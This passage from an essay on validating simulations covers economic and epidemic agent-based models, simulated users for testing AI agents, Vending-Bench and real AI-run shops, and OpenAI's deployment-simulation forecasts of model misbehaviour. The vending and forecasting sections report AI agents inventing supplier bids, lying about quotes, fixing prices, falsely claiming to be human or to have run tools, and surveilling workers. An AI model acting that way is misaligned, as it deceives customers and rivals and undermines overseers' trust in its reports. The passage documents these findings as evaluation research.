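| Forecasts | The model predicts data that its makers did not use | Whether it can predict under new conditions |

Economists can test simple rules in the laboratory by watching how volunteers trade or set prices. Larger models have too many rules to test this way, so modellers take them from management research or from studies of real firms and households.

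According to Fagiolo and colleagues, a published economic model normally has to reproduce known patterns at least roughly. The artificial markets that recreated the 2010 flash crash met this standard. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer (2025) list several achievements in finance, including a better understanding of why calm and turbulent trading days come in spells. But a pattern can have many causes. Suppose a country's income has grown by 2% a year since records began. In one model, households always spend 90% of their income. In another, they spend 2% more than last year, whatever they earn. With the right starting value, both reproduce the record exactly. If income then falls by 10%, spending falls by 10% in the first model but rises by 2% in the second.

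In 2005 the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues recommended testing a model against several observed patterns at once, at different scales, an approach called pattern-oriented modelling. A forest model might have to reproduce both the patchwork of old and young stands and the ages of individual trees. Each extra pattern rules out some wrong models. The approach wouldn't have helped with the two kinds of household, though, because they behave identically until income stops growing steadily.

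A common way to estimate an agent-based model's settings is to pick a few statistics, such as the average and variance of GDP growth, and search for the settings that bring the simulated values closest to the real ones. The choice of statistics is fairly arbitrary, and different choices can give different settings. The modeller also has to run the model many times for every setting tried, which can take too long if the model is large.

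Fagiolo and colleagues report a test that shows how poorly some of these statistics distinguish between processes. Francesco Lamperti took groups of nine or twelve simple random processes, treated each process in turn as the truth, and checked whether a given measure could pick it out of its group. Comparing averages identified the right process in 25 to 58% of cases, depending on the group, and comparing variances did so in only 17 to 33%. Lamperti's own measure, which compares how often short patterns of rises and falls occur, was right in 67 to 100% of cases. But the true process was always among the candidates, which nobody who models a real economy can count on.

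### Comparing one history with many runs

Estimation also depends on whether the model is ergodic. If it is, a modeller can sensibly compare the average of a real record with the average over simulations. Otherwise, each run may settle at a different level, and the real record may be one of many that the same rules could have produced.

There is a simple test for this:

1. Run the model once for 100,000 steps, cut the result into 100 stretches of 1,000 steps, and take the average of each. Label these averages L.
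2. Start the model afresh 100 times with different random numbers, let each run settle down, and take the average of the next 1,000 steps. Label these averages S.
3. Sort all 200 averages by size and count the unbroken blocks of one letter. For example, LLSLSS has four blocks.

If the model is ergodic, the letters come in random order. With m averages of one kind and n of the other, the expected number of blocks is 2mn/(m + n) + 1, which is 101 here. A count below about 90 would happen by chance less than 5% of the time, so it suggests that the separate runs differ from the long one.

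One artificial stock market has 22 traders who make random offers, each within a private limit on what they will pay or accept. This market passes this test, but a variant fails it all 100 times. In the variant, the first buyer's limit is a random number between 200 and 300 and everyone else's limit is based on it, so prices in each market settle somewhere between 150 and 250, depending on the first buyer's limit.

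Suppose this variant were a correct model of a real market where the price is 170. The model's average over many runs is 200, so a modeller who compared that average with the real price would wrongly reject the model or, perhaps worse, adjust its settings until the average was 170. The modeller should instead check whether 170 is an ordinary result for a single run, which it is. But 160 or 240 would have passed this check just as easily, so one history provides very little evidence about whether such a model is right.

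Grazzini and Richiardi (2014), in *Estimation of Ergodic Agent-Based Models by Simulated Minimum Distance*, work out the conditions under which the estimated parameters of an ergodic model approach the true ones as data accumulate. Modellers can check whether a model is ergodic by rerunning it with different random numbers, but they can't check the economy because they can't rerun it. In the standard procedure that Fagiolo and colleagues describe, modellers simply assume that the real system is ergodic.

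A developer who tests a trading agent in a non-ergodic market should therefore report results separately for each level where the price can settle. An agent that makes money on average over a thousand simulated markets might lose money in every market where the price settles below 180, and the developer's customers might all be trading in one of those markets.

### Forecasts of real economies

The strongest evidence for economic agent-based models comes from forecasts. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated Austria at full scale, with millions of agents based on national accounts, census records and other official data. They describe it as the first agent-based model that can compete with two standard kinds of model, vector autoregression and dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE), at forecasting data they had held back.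 Vector autoregression predicts each quantity from the recent values of all the quantities in the model. DSGE models assume that households and firms plan ahead in a consistent way and that random shocks disturb the economy's equilibrium.

Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, added housing markets and more varied households, and fitted the result to all 38 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its forecasts beat those of Poledna's model by a highly significant margin, and also those of AR(1), a simple formula in which a fixed share of any departure from the average carries over to the next period. If growth averages 0.5% a quarter, a third of any departure carries over, and growth this quarter is 1.4%, the forecast for next quarter is 0.5 + 0.9/3 = 0.8%. AR(1) is harder to beat than it looks,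 because quarterly growth is hard to forecast by any method. Still, beating it over many ordinary quarters is weak evidence about how a model would perform in a panic.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) presents a different model of Austria, called DEPLOYERS, which forecasts about as well as Poledna's with far less computing. By one count, Poledna's model needed about 183,000 times as many steps. Both models divide the economy into 64 industries and use an *input-output table*, which records how much each industry buys from every other. Both also assume that firms combine labour, equipment and materials in fixed proportions. They differ in almost everything else, including how firms form expectations and whether firms can be born and die. The paper concludes that the accuracy comes mainly from the table rather than from the agents' rules of behaviour.

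Two models of one country aren't enough to settle this, and a cleaner test would keep the table and change only the rules. But if the conclusion is right, it matters for testing AI agents in such models. An agent might, for example, buy supplies for thousands of firms and ask every seller for a discount. The sellers might agree, refuse, or raise their prices for everyone else. The table records what industries buy from one another, not how they bargain, so a good forecasting record would be no evidence that the simulated sellers react realistically.

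It also matters what the modellers supply and what the model has to predict. For ordinary forecasts, Poledna and colleagues supplied data up to a certain date, and the model predicted what came next. When they used the model to forecast the effects of Austria's coronavirus lockdown, they also supplied the lockdown measures.

*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) did something similar for Britain. Its model was given estimates of how far the lockdown had reduced each industry's workforce and customer demand, and calculated how the losses would spread to suppliers and buyers. The paper rejected the standard assumptions about how firms use inputs. If firms needed all their inputs in fixed proportions, a bakery that lost its accountant would have to stop baking immediately, although in practice it could manage for months. The paper also found that output multipliers,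 a popular shortcut for estimating how far a shock will spread, were only mildly useful. An accurate forecast from such a model is evidence that it handles the spread of a shock well, but not that it could have predicted the pandemic or the government's decision to close shops.

Crises that start inside the economy are a better test of a model's rules. Hommes and Poledna (2026), in *Forecasting economic crises*, study the 2008 recession, the sovereign debt crisis and the pandemic in the euro area. They argue that DSGE models usually miss such events because economists solve them with linear approximations around the economy's normal state, which removes the feedback loops that produce a crisis. An agent-based model can keep these loops, which is a real advantage, but Hommes and Poledna already knew how all three crises had gone, so their study resembles a backtest. Economists have also used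 Poledna's model to explain Canada's inflation after the pandemic, attributing it first to the cost of materials, then to people's expectations, and finally to demand from firms as the economy reopened. That account may well be right, but it explains a single episode after the fact, and a model with different rules might explain the same prices differently.

### CovidSim's 940 inputs

CovidSim, which a team at Imperial College London adapted from an earlier influenza model, places simulated people in households, schools, universities and workplaces, where they can infect one another. The team used it in March 2020 for Report 9, a paper that compared ways of slowing the epidemic.

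In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) examined how much CovidSim's predictions depended on inputs whose exact values were unknown. Many of the model's 940 inputs were irrelevant at the time, such as those for vaccination, and with advice from the Imperial team they picked 60 to vary. Testing every combination of just two values per input would have taken more than a billion billion runs, so they used a method that starts with a few runs and adds more only for inputs that turn out to affect the predictions. This left 19 inputs, and they ran the model about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

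| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People each case infects at the start | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases at which distancing and school closures start, and stop | 60, 15 | 400, 300 |
| Average spread of the inputs (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average spread of predicted deaths | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Amplification | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Share of the variance due to three inputs | about 50% | about 67% |

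Epidemics amplify errors because they grow by multiplication. If each case infects 5% more people than the modeller thinks, then after ten rounds there are about 1.6 times (1.05^10) as many new cases as expected. The stricter scenario had fewer deaths but more relative uncertainty, because a few runs went much worse than the rest.

Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. Edeling and colleagues' runs averaged almost double that, and some unlikely runs reached five or six times as many. In the looser scenario, a single run with the default settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but the model could reach that number in under 200 days with other reasonable settings.

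Even these wide ranges did not capture Britain's real death toll well. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly, probably because the real one began earlier than Report 9 assumed. Varying the 19 inputs could not correct this because Edeling and colleagues held the scenario and the model's structure fixed.

The three most influential inputs to CovidSim were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how far social distancing reduced contacts, and how quickly people with symptoms isolated. The last two describe people's behavior. A developer using CovidSim to test an AI agent that advises on school closures would have to vary at least these three inputs, which is feasible. But the agent's advice might change how willingly people keep their distance, and the developer would have to guess by how much.

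### Things that have never happened before

Weather forecasters have shown that complexity alone doesn't prevent prediction. A simpler example is a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell gets a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule specifies the new value for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some produce very complicated behaviour, but anyone who sees two successive rows can discard every rule that wouldn't produce the second row from the first. In simulations with one of the most complicated rules, about 20 cells of the second row were usually enough to eliminate the other 255.

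Now suppose someone puts a 2 in one of the cells. There are 27 combinations of three values, and the old records cover only eight of them. The rule's output for each of the other 19 could be 0, 1 or 2, so 3^19 rules, more than a billion, fit the records but give different results around the 2. More records from before the 2 appeared would not rule out any of these rules.

In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used the term *wicked problem* for problems that have no agreed formulation and no final solution. Modellers call a system wicked if it is complex and also keeps producing new kinds of participants, products and institutions. They can't tell from earlier data which model describes these additions correctly. A new type of AI agent presents much the same problem.

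This seems a decisive objection to forecasting a society decades ahead. It is weaker for forecasts of a few months, because most new things resemble old ones. Some people who borrow from an AI lender, for example, will still fail to repay. A model of the present can also help detect change. If real data move outside the range the model can produce, something new has probably happened. The southern bluefin tuna commission uses its models this way when it checks for exceptional circumstances.

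### Choosing without forecasting

Many modellers reply that choosing between policies requires less of a model than forecasting does. Edeling and colleagues acknowledge that Report 9 never claimed to predict deaths over the coming months. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once, and it showed that doing nothing would be disastrous. Much of the work on housing also compares rules. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents fast software for economic agent-based models, cites one that the Bank of Italy published in 2021 to study policies for stabilising the property market.

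*Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) gives a precise version of this reply, which it credits to an anonymous referee. Modellers should use the data to narrow down the possible models. If all the remaining models give the same answer to the policy question, the validation has succeeded for that question, even if nobody knows which model is right.

In an invented example, a country of 10 million people has had 20,000 deaths from a new disease, and each case infects 2.4 people when nobody is immune. The disease may kill 1% of infected people, or it may kill 0.4% and have started spreading earlier. Everyone who has survived infection is now immune.

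| | 1% die | 0.4% die |
|---|---|---|
| People infected so far | 2 million | 5 million |
| New infections per case, without restrictions | 1.92 | 1.20 |
| With contacts cut by a fifth | 1.54 | 0.96 |
| With contacts cut by half | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The epidemic shrinks if each case infects fewer than one other person. Cutting contacts by half achieves this in both versions, so by Windrum and colleagues' standard the government can rely on that answer. A cut of a fifth works in only one version, and the death toll so far can't show which version is true. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found the same problem in a full epidemic model. Several sets of assumptions gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions, but very different numbers of infected and immune people. The study varied only four of the model's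 uncertain parameters.

Developers could apply this standard to two versions of a lending agent. If the more cautious version causes fewer bankruptcies in every model that fits the data, they have a good reason to prefer it. As with robots, though, they would need to forecast how often it would do harm before calling it safe.

As with the fishery models, all the surviving models can share a mistake, such as assuming that borrowers never learn which answers the agent favors. Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, similarly criticizes epidemic models for treating people's reactions to restrictions as fixed, when real people comply, resist, learn and grow tired of them. Some researchers now replace the models' hand-written rules with language models, partly to make the simulated reactions more flexible.

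## Simulated people as a test for AI agents

AI agents increasingly answer customers, negotiate with suppliers and manage staff. Testing every new version on human volunteers would be slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model play the person. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, this *simulated user* contacts the agent with a short instruction to follow, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has to help without breaking the company's rules. Afterwards, the test checks whether the company's database matches the correct result.

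### How a simulated person works

Most simulated people consist of an ordinary language model with some software around it:

1. A *profile* describes the person's age, job, personality and goals. Researchers write it by hand, generate it with a model or base it on real data.
2. A *memory* outside the model stores what has happened to the person so far.
3. At each step, the software writes a prompt that combines the profile, the current scene and the most relevant memories.
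4. The model replies with an action, such as sending a message or buying something.
5. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the memory and starts the next step.

The simulated users in τ-bench are simpler and need only an instruction and the conversation so far. In larger projects, researchers have put simulated people in a small town, had them spread misinformation on an imitation social network, and observed whether they stayed at home during a simulated epidemic. Designers of online communities use simulated people to look for problems before real members join. Some developers also train agents on simulated users, so the agents may learn habits that work only on those users.

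Language models are useful for simulating people mainly because they are flexible. A rule-based shopper in an economic model can do only what its programmer listed, while a language model can respond to an offer that nobody foresaw, although its response may differ from a person's.

### How well they imitate people

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who in 2024 interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as the person interviewed. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people did when they retook the survey two weeks later. When given a few demographic details instead of the interview, the model matched their answers about 71% as well.

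This is a strong result for surveys, but simulated customers are rarely based on two-hour interviews, and survey respondents don't have to deal with an agent's mistakes. The models were also less accurate at predicting how the same people would play economic games, which are closer than surveys to what happens in a shop.

Researchers who let simulated people interact have mostly checked them less carefully. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 such studies. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable to the researchers, paid participants or another language model. Most studies ran their simulation only once, although the same prompt can produce different results each time.

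Comparing a simulation with real data doesn't help much if the comparison is about the wrong thing. For example, a new ranking algorithm's effect on a social network depends more on who reacts to whom, and when, than on whether the simulated posts read like real ones. One of the reviewed studies looked at reactions in a simulated version of Reddit. The simulation reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike attracts more of the same, but its users followed the crowd more than real people do.

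### Real customers take the same test

The most direct check is to replace the simulated users with people and keep everything else the same. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. A developer who used that model as the customer would have measured a failure rate of 22.2%, about 40% below the 36.4% measured with people.

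Zhou and colleagues scored how closely the simulated users matched people on each feature of behaviour. The score is twice the smaller of the two groups' rates, divided by the sum of the rates and multiplied by 100, so identical rates score 100. The table shows these scores for the customers that GPT-4o played.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
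| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |

An overall index combines these scores with the agent's success rate and the users' ratings of the agent. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Models that ranked higher as chatbots were not reliably better at simulating people.

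Simulated users also volunteered too much. A real customer might say only that they need help with a return, whereas a simulated one might add a full name, an email address, an order number and an order date. This removes part of the task, because the agent no longer has to work out what to ask. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent for this reason. It found that the most common failure by simulated users barely affected the agent's score, so a developer who looked only at that score would probably miss it.

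Telling the model to act more like a person has had mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, some features moved closer to people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tried only one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt may exist.

The study participants' judgments of success also differed from τ-bench's scores. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures, and said it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those scored as successes. Some of these judgments were probably wrong, since a customer can't see the database, but an agent can also make the right database entry and still leave the customer without an answer.

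Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulated user also affects an agent's measured success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, switching the model that simulated the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. This 8.9-point increase is as large as many improvements a developer might report for a new agent.

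They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how many times the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, from zero to five. The average simulated success rate was therefore exactly 50%. With Americans it was 45.2%, but the averages were close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On those where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

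Luck may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5), so some of those tasks were probably easier than they looked. Luck is a weaker explanation for tasks in the middle of the range.

The simulated users also matched some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. The typical gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for the AAVE speakers. Testing only on simulated users would not have revealed that the agent served some customers much worse.

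Testing with simulated users can also lead developers to prioritize the wrong fixes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. In most of the human failures, the customer had misunderstood something or left out part of the task. A developer who worked from the simulated failures might improve how the agent handles orders but neglect how it handles confused customers.

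In both studies the customers were volunteers acting out a script. People spending their own money may be less patient, or more careful, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. Roboticists similarly use a few real trials to correct their simulators.

### Societies that change with their members

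Even a perfect copy of today's customers could become outdated once an agent is in use. If a chain of shops introduces an agent that sometimes gives discounts, customers will learn to ask for them, share the wording that works and perhaps send their own agents to haggle, and the shops will change their rules in response. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue that a sandbox with fixed tasks, surroundings and scores can't represent this kind of change. They welcome unpredictability and want simulations in which agents and their environment keep changing each other, producing new norms and institutions that nobody programmed.

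Their criticism of fixed tests seems right, but their remedy is hard to check. If a simulated society invents its own institutions, its makers have no records to compare them with. An open-ended simulation could still suggest new dangers to investigate by other means, but it would be weak evidence that a system is safe, because the real society might develop differently.

A more modest approach is to model one kind of platform in detail. In *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a simulator with separate modules for users, videos, viewings and the platform's rules. Most simulated behaviour follows formulas, and language models do selected tasks such as writing profiles and captions. A tester can change one rule while keeping the other starting conditions fixed, and users' reactions then affect what the platform shows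 them. This makes the rule's effect easier to isolate than on a live platform, where other things usually change at the same time.

In one experiment, the simulated platform promoted videos based on a language model's forecasts of trends. Average watch time rose by about 1%, from 9.66 to 9.79 seconds, but views became more concentrated on a few videos. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all videos get equal views and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of them, rose from 0.886 to 0.964. A platform might want to know about such a trade-off before trying the change on real users.

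Zhang and colleagues checked whether their simulator reproduced general patterns, such as a few creators earning most of the money, but did not fit it to records from a particular platform. The simulator can decide whether a viewer likes a video by comparing the viewer's interests with random numbers generated from the video's keywords, so a good match doesn't necessarily mean that the viewer likes the subject.

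A company with its own records could go further by fitting the simulator to data from before a past rule change, then checking whether it predicts what users did afterwards. If the simulator passed several such checks, the company would have good reason to trust it on similar changes, but less reason to trust it on a new kind of agent.

### A shop in simulation and in the office

Running a small shop is one of the few jobs that AI agents have done in both a simulation and the real world. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, created Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the first version, a formula calculated sales from prices, the season and the weather, so no customer could ask for a discount. Even so, agents in some runs misread delivery dates, forgot orders or began writing long, agitated messages,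 and they rarely recovered.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment, and Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

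By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that offered $50 of store credit for $1. One customer ordered 1,000 of these, worth $50,000, for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It cancelled these deals only after a customer asked whether they were financially viable and it consulted Andon Labs.

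Newer models and better tools helped. According to the second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December, when the shops ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had spread to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making the AI shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Adding an AI chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

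Customers also found new tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Another persuaded the shopkeeper that an employee had been elected chief executive. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a machine in a newspaper's offices with a starting balance of $1,000, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke (Futurism).

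Andon Labs applied lessons from the real machines to Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delivery problems, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Recent models have behaved much more ruthlessly in these simulations than the agents in the office shops did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers in a competitive version and set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. Its rivals were GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and all three could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

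Claude Fable 5 had behaved similarly in June 2026. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how it told a supplier about a lower quote that did not exist and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. Against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

| Failure | In simulation | In the real shops |
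|---|---|---|
| Losing focus | Forgotten orders and agitated messages | All-night chats between agents about "eternal transcendence" |
| False statements | To suppliers, for a better price | Mostly to customers, to please them |
| Giving money away | Customers could not ask for it in the first version | Discounts, credits and refunds on request |
| Fixing prices | With competing agents | No competing agents in the office |

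The simulation had therefore given some warning that agents would lose focus over long periods, but little warning of the costliest failures in the offices, which began with customers' requests. Agents lied in both places, but for different reasons. They lied to make money in the later simulations, whereas almost all the deception that Andon Labs found in its real machines in 2025 served to please someone. For example, GPT-5 made up a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart and described its inputs in detail.

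It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the setting and how much from the models. The office shops mostly ran on models from 2025, while the most ruthless behavior came from models released in 2026. Nobody has published a fair comparison of the same model in both settings. The office customers were also unusual, because many worked in AI and tried to trick the agents several times a day. This makes the test less realistic, which Andon Labs accepts because it also exposes more faults.

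Shops open to the public give a better idea of ordinary use. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the office experiment led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna hires staff, chooses the stock and sets prices, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

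Luna's reported mistakes had less to do with tricky customers. They include muddled staff schedules and poor judgement about stock, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) also lists false statements about the store, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan.

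At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff pointed this out, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). A simulated café would reveal the mistake with the eggs only if its designer had thought to leave out the stove. In the real café, staff limited the damage, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent would do without them.

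### Markets made of agents

When customers also use agents, testers need to simulate a whole market. In November 2025 Microsoft released Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulation in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search system showed them the right businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave quick replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality.

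If real shopping agents had the same bias, businesses would have a good reason to spend money on faster replies and less reason to improve their products. A simulation whose sellers never change their strategy would reveal the bias but not how sellers would respond to it. A developer can check for the bias fairly easily outside the simulation by showing an agent the same real offers in a different order and seeing whether its choice changes.

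Researchers at Google DeepMind used the term "sandbox economy" in 2025 for a market in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify such markets by whether someone designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how easily their effects spread to the human economy. If nobody designs one, they expect a large market to arise anyway, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They propose, among other measures, auctions that would give agents acting for different people a fair share of resources. Despite its name, a sandbox economy could be a working market with real money, so a mistake in its rules could cost people money before anyone had tested a remedy.

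The simulated cartels roughly resemble the German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software. But that software set prices without discussing them, while the agents in Vending-Bench could negotiate by email. Agents that can talk may agree much faster, although GPT-5.6 Sol's early price cut suggests they may not keep the agreement. Their emails would also give a regulator written evidence of an agreement, which is missing in the petrol stations' case.

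## OpenAI's forecasts of how a model will behave after release

Developers who don't trust simulated customers can test a model on messages from real ones. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to do this, called *deployment simulation*. Before it releases a new model for ChatGPT, it takes real conversations that people had with the previous model and has the new model write the next reply. It counts misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how the model will behave after release, then counts it the same way after release to check the forecast.

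### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure:

1. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
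4. Another language model, the grader, checks every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users.

For example, a user may have asked the old model to look up a train time. If the new model writes that it checked the timetable when it didn't, the grader flags the reply as a false claim about tools.

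The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's programming agent Codex, so the forecasts apply mainly to ordinary chats. The team made the forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real counts.

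### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

The team forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows six of them, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
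| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI's forecast was furthest off for this behavior, which was about 21 times more common than predicted. The forecast probably rested on only about three flagged replies, but at the real rate there should have been about 70, so bad luck can't explain the gap.

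Most forecasts were much closer, with a median error across the releases of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 over 60 pairs, on a logarithmic scale. Reusing the previous model's rates as a forecast can also give a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times more common than others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates was about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

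The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the simple assumption that rates stay the same, but it did not. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the count they later observed. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Its failure with fabricated facts almost exactly offset its success with false claims about tools, and its average would still have been slightly worse without calculator hacking.

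The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. But a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared the old model's simulated rate with the new model's, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. They also tried predicting the direction from OpenAI's usual hard test prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, there were 13 large changes in those categories. Predictions from the simulation had the right direction for 12 of them, and predictions from the hard prompts for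 7, about what coin tosses would achieve. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the prompts couldn't indicate a direction.

That comparison also selects cases by what happened later, whereas a developer would want to know how often the simulation is right when it predicts a large change. In the published figures for the same nine categories, the simulation predicted at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. This is good evidence that a large predicted change in forbidden content deserves attention before release.

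There is less evidence on new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common. The automated audit would have found it before release, but the researchers established this only afterwards.

### Splitting the error

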